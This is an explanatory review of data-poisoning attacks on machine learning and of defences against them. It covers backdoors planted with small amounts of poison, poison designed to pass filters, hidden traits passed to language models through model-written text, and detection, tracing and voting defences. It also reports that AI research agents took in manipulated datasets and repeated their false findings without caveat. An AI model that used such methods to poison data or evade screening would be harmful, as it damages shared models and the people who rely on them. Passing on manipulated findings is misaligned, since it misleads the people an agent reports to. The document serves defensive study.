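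Poison Fountain asks website owners to add links that lead *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, to bad training data. According to Red Hot Cyber, the data is probably code with logic errors that are hard to spot. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion thread about the project, a commenter quotes its statement of purpose, which begins by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has warned that AI could threaten humanity.

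The founders may work in the AI industry, but they publish text online and wait for a crawler to collect it, as anyone with a website could. Nothing in the reports suggests that they use their jobs to reach a company's training data.

Poison Fountain's organizers appear to expect too much from the research that inspired them. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the idea to evidence that a small amount of malicious data can be enough to poison a model. Red Hot Cyber identifies that evidence as Anthropic's October 2025 study, in which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. The backdoor relied on a trigger that was absent from the clean data, so clean examples did not counteract it. Faulty code for ordinary programming tasks lacks this advantage because the web is full of working code for the same tasks. Poison Fountain would probably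 need far more than 250 pages to make a model noticeably worse at programming, and no measured effect on any model has come to light.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* treats data-poisoning campaigns as a form of protest but warns of collateral damage. The risk may be greater for smaller projects. A large AI company can afford to filter its web data heavily, while someone who pads a small contribution to a shared pool with scraped code might pass on errors in that code without noticing.

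### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach organisations that would never announce an incident. In one of the first, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed machine-learning developers and security incident responders at 28 organisations about how prepared they were and which attack would hurt them most. At 25 of the organisations, people said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. Respondents chose data poisoning more often than any other attack.

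The well-known failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may explain that choice. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 and designed it to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, Tay began to write abusive messages too, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The interviews measured concern and preparedness, so they can't show how many of the 28 organisations had been attacked.

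Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked about attacks in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning in companies. Some had seen attacks on systems in use. The researchers found no characteristics in their sample, such as an organisation's size, that predicted which organisations had been exposed. Organisations that had been exposed to threats, or expected to become a target, had more defences in place.

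Survey answers depend on what respondents think an attack is. In 15 interviews for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues found that developers often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. Respondents may report a database leak as an attack on their AI system, or fail to report poisoned training data because the model seemed fine.

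The most alarming figure comes from a 2025 survey by IO, a company that sells compliance software. Of about 3,000 security managers in the United Kingdom and the United States, 26% said that data poisoning had hit their organisation in the past year. This is better evidence that security managers are worried about poisoning than that somebody has poisoned their models. If a quarter of organisations had found poison in their training data, there should be more than a handful of documented cases, even allowing for secrecy. Many respondents may have counted bad data of any kind, or attacks that fed malicious text to a finished chatbot. IO also sells products to worried security managers, so it may benefit from an alarming result.

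Collections of incidents are smaller but easier to check. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 security incidents involving AI, drawn from published reports and new reports from practitioners. Many of these incidents resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy, which leaves attackers little need for clever methods.

### The dispute over realism

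In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the assumptions behind published attacks with how companies use AI. They surveyed 271 practitioners on topics such as who could access their training data and models. For each of the six most studied types of attack, they found real systems that matched the usual assumptions. But they also concluded that research often assumes attackers have information that companies seldom expose.

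In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) objected to the amount of poison assumed in research on federated learning. Researchers had often assumed that attackers control about 20% of the contributors, which would mean 200,000 phones for an app with a million users. With more plausible numbers, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even simple defences that need little computation made such systems highly robust. However, they tested attacks on overall accuracy, which need much more poison than backdoors do.

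*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers prefer easy methods that work well enough. Many published attacks instead rely on gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how to change each input to have the most effect on the model. Tian's account of the ByteDance case fits this argument well, since a person who wants to hold up a colleague's project can stop the colleague's jobs.

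The other side answers that insiders already have the access that critics consider unrealistic. A hospital that supplies 5% of a pool can poison 0.1% of it without hacking anything. The complaint about gradients also has less force here, because Chaudhari and colleagues planted their backdoor with only a white pixel and false labels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that outsiders need more resources to add more poison, but an insider needs little more for the second hundred poisoned scans than for the first.

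In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues analyze eight scenarios, including attacks on image classifiers, federated learning and systems that allocate organs for transplant. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system regardless of the dataset's size, often with a success rate above 60%. They expect detection to take 6 to 12 months, if it happens at all.

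In one scenario, a group of people make medical appointments and describe invented symptoms. Software that writes up consultations records what they say, and the records later become training data. Nobody breaks into any system, and each record accurately describes a real conversation. In another scenario, a supplier's compromised model reaches between 50 and 200 institutions. Abtahi and colleagues also point out that privacy laws can protect an attacker by restricting the comparisons across patients and hospitals that might expose a pattern.

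All these numbers are estimates based on published work. Abtahi and colleagues did not poison a medical system, and they had no data on real attacks from which to measure detection time. The lower end of their range is plausible for a simple trigger with false labels, but "whatever the size of the dataset" overstates the evidence for other attacks. Rando and Tramèr's chatbot backdoors and Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors took far more than 500 samples, and clean-label attacks mostly failed on networks trained from scratch. A 60% success rate on a public image collection is also weak evidence for what would happen in a hospital, where the scanner, patients and training method are all different.

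Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of pool. The critics are most convincing about large, open systems, where one person controls a tiny share and knows little about the rest. In a consortium of 20 hospitals, one dishonest member has a large share by default and probably knows which public network the project will start from. But insiders may have an easier way to do damage than poisoning, as Tian did. Poisoning makes most sense for an insider who wants the model to be deployed with a hidden fault, which is a rarer aim than delaying a rival and isn't involved in any of the public cases.

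### Why nobody knows how common poisoning is

All the public cases were conspicuous. ByteDance's training runs failed, the antivirus products blocked harmless files, the ransomware samples arrived in a burst, and Poison Fountain advertised itself. A successful backdoor gives no such sign, and if the attacker never uses the trigger, the victim may replace the model a year later without learning that the backdoor was there.

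No survey, however large, can correct for attacks that victims don't notice. Suppose researchers ask 300 randomly chosen organisations, and none has noticed a poisoned training set. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all organisations have noticed an attack. But the share that has suffered one could be as high as 20% if victims notice one attack in 20, or as high as 2% if they notice half. Nobody has measured how often victims notice attacks, so the survey can't show whether poisoning is rare or common.

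Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but did not comment publicly until October, after rumours had spread. A hospital that discovered a poisoned diagnostic model would have to consider its patients, its regulator and the other members of the consortium, and might be unable to prove that anyone had acted deliberately. The 100 strange scans could equally have come from a faulty export script, in which case the incident would be recorded as a data-quality problem and left out of any catalogue of attacks.

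## Finding poisoned data before and after training

*Screening* means examining the pool and removing suspicious samples before training the model that people will use. It can only find poison that looks different from honest data. *Tracing* means working back from a harmful mistake made by that model to the samples or contributors that caused it. This can find even poison that looks ordinary, but only if somebody notices the mistake and the project has kept records from training.

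### Outliers and second opinions

The simplest screening method is to remove outliers. The curator converts each scan into a list of numbers, averages the lists for all scans labelled "healthy" and discards the scans farthest from the average. Other filters discard a scan if the scans most similar to it have a different label, or if a trained model still has a high loss on it.

These filters catch crude errors, such as an X-ray of a knee, but they also remove rare honest cases. If the curator discards the most extreme 1% of the 100,000 scans, at least 900 of the 1,000 discarded scans are honest, because only 100 are poisoned. Many of those honest scans may show the rare conditions that led the hospitals to pool their data. A filter can also compare whole contributors, like the one Konstantinov and colleagues built, but 100 poisoned scans are too few to make one hospital stand out.

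A second annotator can relabel some of the scans without seeing the original labels. This should expose false labels, but honest annotators disagree too. Suppose radiologists disagree on 5% of ordinary scans, and a second radiologist rereads 250 scans from each of the 20 hospitals. An honest hospital will have 12 or 13 disagreements on average. The hospital that mislabelled 100 of its 5,000 scans will have about 17, but by chance about two of the 19 honest hospitals will have at least as many. If the second radiologist rereads everything, the attacker's hospital will have about 345 disagreements and an honest one about 250. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the project has to pay for a second reading of every scan.

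Even a complete second reading won't find clean-label poison, because the second annotator will agree with the label. The check also depends on the annotators deciding independently, which they don't if both rely on the same software.

### Looking at a model's features

A network that has learned a backdoor must detect the trigger somewhere in its layers, since it uses the trigger to choose the label. Poisoned scans may therefore form a separate group in the network's features, even if they look much like the others to a person. Two methods from 2018 use this idea. Tran, Li and Madry introduced one of them in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For the hospital pool, it would work as follows:

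1. Train a model on the whole pool, including any poison.
2. Run every scan labelled "healthy" through the model and save its features.
3. Subtract the average of these features from the features of each scan.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each scan by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the scans with the highest scores, do the same for the other labels, and train a new model on what is left.

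A scan with features f has the score (v · (f − f̄))², where f̄ is the average of the features and v is the direction in which they vary most. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many samples as they expect to be poisoned, so the curator has to guess how large the attack might be.

The method works only if the poison strongly affects the direction v. If a share ε of the scans is poisoned and lies at a distance D from the clean ones, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in its own direction. As a rough rule, this should exceed the clean scans' largest variance in any direction. With 100 poisoned scans among 50,000 labelled "healthy", ε is 0.2%, and the poison would have to lie about 22 standard deviations from the clean scans. Within the attacker's own 2,500 "healthy" scans, ε is 4%, and about five standard deviations would be enough, so the method works much better on one hospital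 at a time.

The other method, *activation clustering*, comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues. It splits the features for each label into two groups and treats a small, clearly separate group as suspicious.

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested spectral signatures against several attacks. They measured *precision*, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and *recall*, the share of poisoned samples that the method flags. For a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, precision was 95% and recall 92%. When the trigger was a real pair of glasses in photographs of faces, precision fell to 43% and recall to 67%. For a clean-label backdoor in malware data, precision was 2% and recall 15%.

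Both image tests used training data that was 10% poisoned, a hundred times the 0.1% in the hospital example. Even the good result for BadNets may therefore not hold for a small attack on a large pool.

An attacker can also prevent the separate group from forming, for example by making the trigger work only on inputs from a particular class. The network then has to consider the trigger and the ordinary content together. According to Shan and colleagues, the paper that introduced this attack reported that it made poisoned and clean samples inseparable in the network's features.

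### Poison made to pass a filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang examined what happens when an attacker plans for sanitisation, the removal of suspicious samples before training. They tested filters based on distance from the average, nearest neighbours, training loss and directions of variation.

"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" describes attacks that evade filters meant to remove poisoned data. The attacks place poisoned samples close together, so that each has neighbours with the same false label and none looks isolated. They also search for the most damaging samples that the filter would accept. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a model that classified film reviews rose from 12% to 29%. Older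 attacks that ignored the filters failed against them, so filtering at least makes an attacker do more work.

These were availability attacks on simple classifiers, and they needed a lot of poisoned data. In the hospital pool, 3% is 3,000 scans, or 60% of one contributor's share. The increase in error would also be obvious on a test set the attacker had not touched. A backdoor doesn't need to damage accuracy, so its designer has more freedom to choose samples that pass the filter.

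### Hidden traits in text written by models

Contributors increasingly use language models to write training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such examples can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in them. They instructed a model, the *teacher*, to love cats, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second model, the *student*, on these answers, without the instruction about cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

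The effect appeared only if the teacher and student started as the same pretrained model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that it fell almost to zero when GPT-4o wrote the data and Qwen, an open model from another company, trained on it. This fits the idea that the numbers contain no message about cats that any reader could decode. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, it becomes more like the teacher in general, including in its preference for cats.

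The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues had used for their open models. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

Here B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the *rank*, sets how complicated it can be. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

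Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals. After low-rank fine-tuning, the rate was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. At rank 32, removing the model's standard opening instruction before asking the question reduced the rate to 13%.

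Some researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That seems well supported for open models, but Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish its method, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies there.

*Phantom Transfer* shows that a related attack works without a shared base. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to love a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday requests. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the subject. They also had a language model rate each remaining answer three times, and discarded the answer if any rating showed a trace of favourable sentiment.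 The remaining answers, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a question about what an API is, looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

Student models from other companies still picked up the preference. The researchers asked each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ___" and counted how often it named the subject. They also tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 Mini, trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3. The first row shows the result of removing a random 10% of the data, for comparison.

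| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Language model that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model rewrote every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

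Models trained on clean answers scored close to zero. Rewriting cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24% but failed completely for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from rewriting and from the informed reviewer as marginal, which understates the effect of rewriting. The classifier stopped only the attack for Stalin, even though the researchers had trained it on poison for the same four subjects, an advantage no real defender would have.

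Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar associations between subjects and styles of wording during pretraining. A teacher model with a preference for the United Kingdom might use slightly British phrasing, and a student model from another company would link that phrasing to the country. The attack was stronger with open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such differences in wording. But the cause is still uncertain because nobody has identified the features that carry the preference.

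The attack is less suited to one contributor among many. In the main experiments, the teacher produced all of the data. When the researchers added clean samples, success depended on the poisoned fraction, so 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggers. A likely reason is that a general preference has no rare pattern of its own, so ordinary answers can counteract it. A contributor with 5% of the pool would probably achieve little. But a project that has a single model write all its fine-tuning answers lets whoever controls that model poison the whole training set.

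A version with a trigger also passed the filters. It made students name Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of this version's 50,000 samples were poisoned.

### AI systems as reviewers of data

A curator can't read 100,000 text samples but can have a language model do it, which works well for obvious poison. In control tests by Draganov and colleagues, a model given no information about the attack flagged every sample containing a strange trigger word. In another test, GPT-5 received a description of a code hidden in multiple-choice answers, including the codebook. It removed all 1,035 coded samples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. These are among the best detection results of 2026, but the second depended on information that an attacker would keep secret.

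Reading samples one at a time was almost useless for finding the poison in the Phantom Transfer data. A reviewer that had not been told about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. Even with a full description of the attack and its subject, the reviewer never flagged more than 5.8% of the poisoned samples. Draganov and colleagues also thought the samples looked harmless, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

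An AI system may also have to judge whether a whole dataset is trustworthy. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested this in *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026). They altered copies of real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety. Some copies contradicted the original finding and others exaggerated it. Each came with a description that presented the altered data as sound. The researchers made the copies available through sites where scientists share data, such as GitHub and Kaggle, but kept them private so that nobody else could find them.

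Three AI research systems then investigated the subjects, using prompts that didn't mention any dataset. The systems were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). They fetched the altered copy in 84% of 450 runs and noticed the manipulation in only 6%. In 49.6% of runs, the final report repeated the false finding without any caveat. The attacker succeeded completely in 62% of runs with Gemini, 55% with Claude and 31% with Codex.

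In some runs, a system that had both versions criticised the methods behind the genuine data and accepted the altered copy. Some reports even described the altered study as pre-registered, meaning its authors had published their plan in advance, although the description didn't include this. Prompting the systems for a critical analysis made the attack succeed less often, seemingly by changing which data they chose, but it didn't help them recognise the manipulation.

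Gyevnár and colleagues tried two remedies in a further 450 runs, a third of which used neither. Telling the systems to act as rigorous and honest scientists reduced the attacker's rate of complete success to 17%. The other remedy added a five-part audit, in which the systems had to look for papers that used the dataset, check signs of use such as downloads, search for statistical anomalies, compare the data with related datasets, and consider whether someone had poisoned it. With the audit, no report repeated the false finding without a caveat, and the systems detected the manipulation in 77% of runs.

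Zero successes in 150 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and the attackers had not designed the data to pass the audit. The false data also reached these systems while they were working, not through training. Still, the results suggest that a consortium should give an AI reviewer specific checks, which work better than a general instruction to be careful, and shouldn't count a contributor's own description as evidence that its data is good. The most useful warning signs were conflicts with related datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values. A consortium has plenty of related data to compare, since every contributor supplies some. But 100 scans with a white square would barely change any hospital's statistics, so this kind of audit could easily miss them.

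### Tracing a mistake to the training data

An attacker has to use a backdoor to benefit from it, which gives tracing an advantage over screening. Once somebody sees the model label a marked pneumonia scan "healthy", investigators have an example of what the poison was meant to do.

The method by Shan and colleagues needs the exact input, the model's wrong answer, the model itself and all of its training data. It doesn't need to know the type of attack. It repeatedly splits the training data into two groups and discards a group that isn't responsible, until only the poison remains:

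1. For each training sample, estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that sample. Samples with similar effects end up close together.
2. Divide the samples into two groups according to these effects.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group. To do this, fine-tune the copy so that it gives every class an equal probability on that group, while it keeps its usual answers on everything else.
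4. Give the copy the input that caused the mistake. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group is innocent, and the investigator discards it.
5. Split the remaining samples again, and stop when no further group turns out to be innocent.

Step 4 assumes that honest samples don't support the attacker's answer. In a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the loss for that answer was 0.09 before any forgetting, a probability of about 91%. After the model forgot an innocent group, the loss was 0.02, or 98%. After it forgot a poisoned group, the loss was 6.91, or about 0.1%.

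Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Each figure is an average over 1,000 mistakes. The attacks included clean-label ones that defeated spectral signatures and other filters. A trace on one graphics card took about 11 minutes for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and three and a half hours for 2.6 million photographs of faces. Shan and colleagues also traced ordinary errors and mistakes caused by tampering with the input alone, and the method never attributed them to poison.

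An attacker who knows the method can try to make the poison resemble honest data in step 1. When the researchers did this to one backdoor, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, while the trace's precision was still 96%. The poison has to influence the model to work, and the method measures that influence.

Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that if investigators remove only the poisoned samples a trace identifies and then retrain, the samples it missed can bring the backdoor back. Shan and colleagues found that the samples their method missed contributed little to one attack, which is reassuring when recall is 97% but not when it is much lower. A project that knows which contributor supplied the poison can be more cautious and remove all of that contributor's data before retraining.

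### Scoring each contributor

The method by Shan and colleagues identifies poisoned samples, so investigators need a separate record of who supplied them. It also requires access to everyone's data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) traces poison directly to contributors in projects that use secure multiparty computation to keep the data private. Chaudhari and Oprea, who also worked on *UTrace*, had shown in earlier experiments that this kind of training does not keep out poisoned data.

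UTrace needs one wrong answer and a record made during training. The calculation uses *gradients*. A sample's gradient shows how each of the model's weights would have to change to reduce the loss on that sample. If a poisoned scan teaches the model that a white square means "healthy", its gradient should point in much the same direction as the gradient for the mistake that the attacker wanted. The procedure is as follows:

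1. At several moments during training, save the model and calculate every sample's gradient for the last layer or two. Compress the gradients and store them.
2. When someone reports a mistake, calculate its gradient at each of those moments, using the wrong answer as the label.
3. Compare each sample's gradient with that of the mistake. The *cosine similarity* is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
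4. Multiply each similarity by the learning rate at that moment, and add up the results to get the sample's score.
5. Average the k highest scores within each contributor's data, and rank the contributors by this average.

The score of a contributor i is therefore

sᵢ = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest sample scores in i's data).

Averaging all of a contributor's scores, instead of only the k highest, would let honest data hide a small attack. If 100 of a hospital's 5,000 scans had a score of 0.9 and the others averaged zero, the average across all its scans would be only 0.018, while the average of its 32 highest scores would be 0.9. In the experiments, k = 32 worked well for several attacks. With much smaller values, the method could miss the poison, and with much larger ones it included too many honest samples.

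Contributors don't have to keep their data or be available for the trace, because it uses the stored gradients instead. If a project saved each scan's gradient at ten points during training and compressed each gradient to 1,000 numbers, the record for 100,000 scans would be about 4 gigabytes.

Rose and colleagues set the threshold for accusing a contributor so that only 0.1% of scores would exceed it when the mistake was ordinary. The table shows how often UTrace accused the malicious contributors in a pool of ten that trained on CIFAR-10.

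| Attack | Poison labels | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets backdoor | False | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Mislabelled group of similar images | False | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew, a targeted attack | Correct | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a backdoor | Correct | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace was nearly perfect against BadNets but missed most clean-label attacks. Its ranking of contributors was better than the table suggests. When a single malicious contributor used Witches' Brew, UTrace always ranked that contributor first, but half the time the score was too low for an accusation. A project could start by investigating the contributors at the top of the ranking, but someone will rank first even when nobody has done anything wrong.

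Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with Camel, an earlier method that makes the model forget one contributor's data at a time and checks whether the mistake goes away. Camel was better at tracing Sleeper Agent. But if two hospitals submit the same poison, removing either one's data leaves the backdoor in place, so both can appear innocent. UTrace doesn't have this problem, because a sample's gradient is the same no matter how many copies of it exist. In one attack designed to exploit how Camel makes the model forget data, Camel's ranking score for a single malicious contributor fell to 0.32 out of 1, while UTrace still ranked that contributor first every time.

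The privacy protection makes tracing slow. With ten contributors and CIFAR-10, preparing the record took 374 hours under the weaker of two security assumptions and 1,372 hours under the stronger one, even over a fast local network. Camel needed about twice as long. After that, each trace with UTrace took between 44 seconds and about three and a half minutes on the same network, or up to six hours over a slower connection. A consortium that trains on an ordinary merged pool would avoid most of this delay.

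In federated learning, the server receives only the contributors' updates. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) introduced FLForensics for this case in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. The method also starts from a misclassified input. They prove that it can separate honest from malicious contributors under a formal definition of poisoning, and they report that it worked on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it. They also found that defences used during training often had limited effect when contributors' data differed greatly, which is normal for hospitals.

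Every method requires a project to prepare before an attack. Screening needs only the pool and perhaps a trial model, so a project can do it whenever it has the data. A project can't use the method by Shan and colleagues if it has deleted its training data, or UTrace if it didn't save the gradients. Both methods also depend on someone recognising that a mistake is worth investigating, and a doctor who sees the model miss a case of pneumonia may just assume that it isn't perfect.

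### Blaming an innocent contributor

A false accusation could get a hospital removed from the consortium or lead to a lawsuit. If investigators trace many ordinary errors, they will falsely implicate some contributors by chance. Suppose an honest contributor has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold each time an error is traced. With 20 such contributors, tracing one error has about a 2% chance of implicating at least one of them. If the results are independent, tracing 100 errors raises that chance to about 86%.

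An attacker can also deliberately cause a false accusation by preparing a mistake that traces back to another contributor, which Shan and colleagues call a "false flag" attack. For example, an attacker who knew that a rival hospital had accidentally mislabelled some unusual scans could give the model a similar scan and report its wrong answer as evidence of poisoning. The trace would correctly lead to the rival's data, but it could not show that the labels were an honest error.

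UTrace assumes that the people who report mistakes are honest. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious reporter could use it to incriminate a contributor. As a partial defence, they suggest cryptographic commitments, which stop someone from changing an input or answer after the fact. These would prove that the model gave the reported answer, but a reporter could still choose the input to incriminate a particular contributor.

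Another reason for caution is that contributors can manipulate similar scores, which researchers have studied as a way to decide how much to pay people for their data. Wang and Deng (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, showed that a contributor can alter its data to look more influential. One of their attacks used the tendency of unusual samples to get high scores, and it increased the contributor's payment by 185% to 643%. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, found that an attacker could systematically tamper with another common type of score in simple models. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that a participant in distributed training can steer such scores without reducing the model's accuracy.

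These attacks show that a high score doesn't prove responsibility when contributors have a reason to manipulate it. None of them targeted UTrace, though, and a contributor who wants more money tries to raise their score, while a poisoner wants a low one. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action, and that investigators assign blame only if they have reliable records of where the data came from, such as signed ones. Even then, a correct trace leads only to the hospital's account, and investigators still have to find out who was using it.

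## Training methods that limit each contributor's influence

Screening and tracing only help if they lead someone to the poisoned data. A project can also use training methods that limit any one contributor's influence on the model, even if nobody finds it. The simplest way is to cap how much data each contributor may supply.

### Caps on each contributor's share

Some data collectors set quotas so that a single source doesn't dominate the pool. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that quotas also reduce the fraction of the data an attacker could control. In the hospital example, a 5% cap limits each of the 20 hospitals to 5,000 scans, but a backdoor that needs 100 scans uses only 2% of that allowance. To rule it out with a cap alone, the project would have to accept fewer than 100 scans from each hospital. That would shrink the pool from 100,000 scans to fewer than 2,000, and the attacker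 could still poison 5% of them.

Caps work better against attacks that need a lot of data. The chatbot backdoor that Rando and Tramèr tested required poisoning about 5% of all ratings, so a limit of 1% per annotator would force an attacker to control at least five annotators. This assumes that the annotators are different people. The limit is easier to evade on an open platform, where one person can register five accounts, than in a project whose contributors are hospitals, which are much harder to fake.

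### Separate models that vote

An *ensemble*, a group of models that decide by voting, limits influence more strictly. It works as follows:

1. Split the pool into parts, with each sample in only one part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new scan to all the models.
4. Answer with the label that gets the most votes.

A poisoned sample can affect only the model trained on its part of the training set, and that model has one vote no matter how badly the attacker has corrupted it.

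Suppose that 15 of 20 models label a scan "pneumonia" and five label it "healthy", a margin of 10 votes. An attacker who makes one model switch sides takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so the margin falls by two. If t models are poisoned, the margin can fall by at most 2t, and the answer therefore stands whenever

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2t.

In the example, four poisoned models could bring the vote to 11 against 9, and a fifth could force a tie, so the answer is safe against four. This kind of proof is called *certified robustness*. It makes no assumptions about what the poison looks like or how much the attacker knows. If the attacker has already poisoned up to four models, it also guarantees that the clean versions would have given the same answer. The number of poisoned models an answer can withstand depends on the scan, and ranges from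 nine for a unanimous vote to none for a vote of 11 to 9.

Unlike the theorems about average error, the guarantee covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. If one hospital has planted the white square, the other 19 models haven't been trained to treat it as a sign of health, so they should vote on a marked scan much as they would on an unmarked one.

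### Random parts or one part per contributor

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a single dataset into parts, regardless of who supplied each sample. It assigns each sample to a part based on the sample's own content, for example by adding up its pixel values, so an attacker who inserts a sample can't move honest samples into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so the method sorts the samples in each part and fixes the random seed.

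The table shows their results on two image collections. The last column gives the number of images an attacker could insert or delete while at least half of the test images kept a correct, certified answer. Altering an image counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
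| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Splitting the training set into more parts means an attacker has to overturn more votes, but each model learns from less data. MNIST digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 images each still give a useful vote. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 made the vote less accurate and the guarantee weaker, because the models agreed less often.

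*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened this design's guarantees by using each sample in several models. There may be little left to gain, though. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learning method needs n samples for a task, a set of N samples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. Voting comes close to that limit, since N samples can be split into N/n parts that are each large enough to learn from. If it took 5,000 scans to learn to recognise pneumonia, the hospitals' pool could withstand roughly 20 poisoned scans.

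A hospital with 100 poisoned scans would easily exceed this. If the scans are split at random into 20 parts, each part has a 99.4% chance of receiving at least one poisoned scan. The guarantee has to assume that these few scans can plant a backdoor in every model, although they may not be enough. If each hospital's scans form their own part, all 100 are used to train the same model. The attacker could poison all 5,000 of the hospital's scans and still control only one vote in 20. This is a practical reason to record who sent what, which Konstantinov and colleagues showed to be necessary for a general guarantee.

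Splitting the training set into random parts works better when the attacker can change only labels, as an annotator can. Every model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, so only the labels need to be split. With this method and 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. An annotator who sets 10,000 labels could exceed that number too, so a project with few annotators should probably put each annotator's labels in a separate part.

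### The SafeNet defence

In SafeNet, a defence by Chaudhari and colleagues, each contributor trains a model on its own computers and sets aside a tenth of its data for a shared test set. The servers check every model on this test set, exclude those below a chosen accuracy, and combine the predictions of the rest by vote. No individual server can see the models or the test data.

The accuracy check removes useless models but misses careful attacks, because a model with a backdoor does well on clean images. The vote protects against these attacks, even if a contributor ignores its data and tampers with its model directly.

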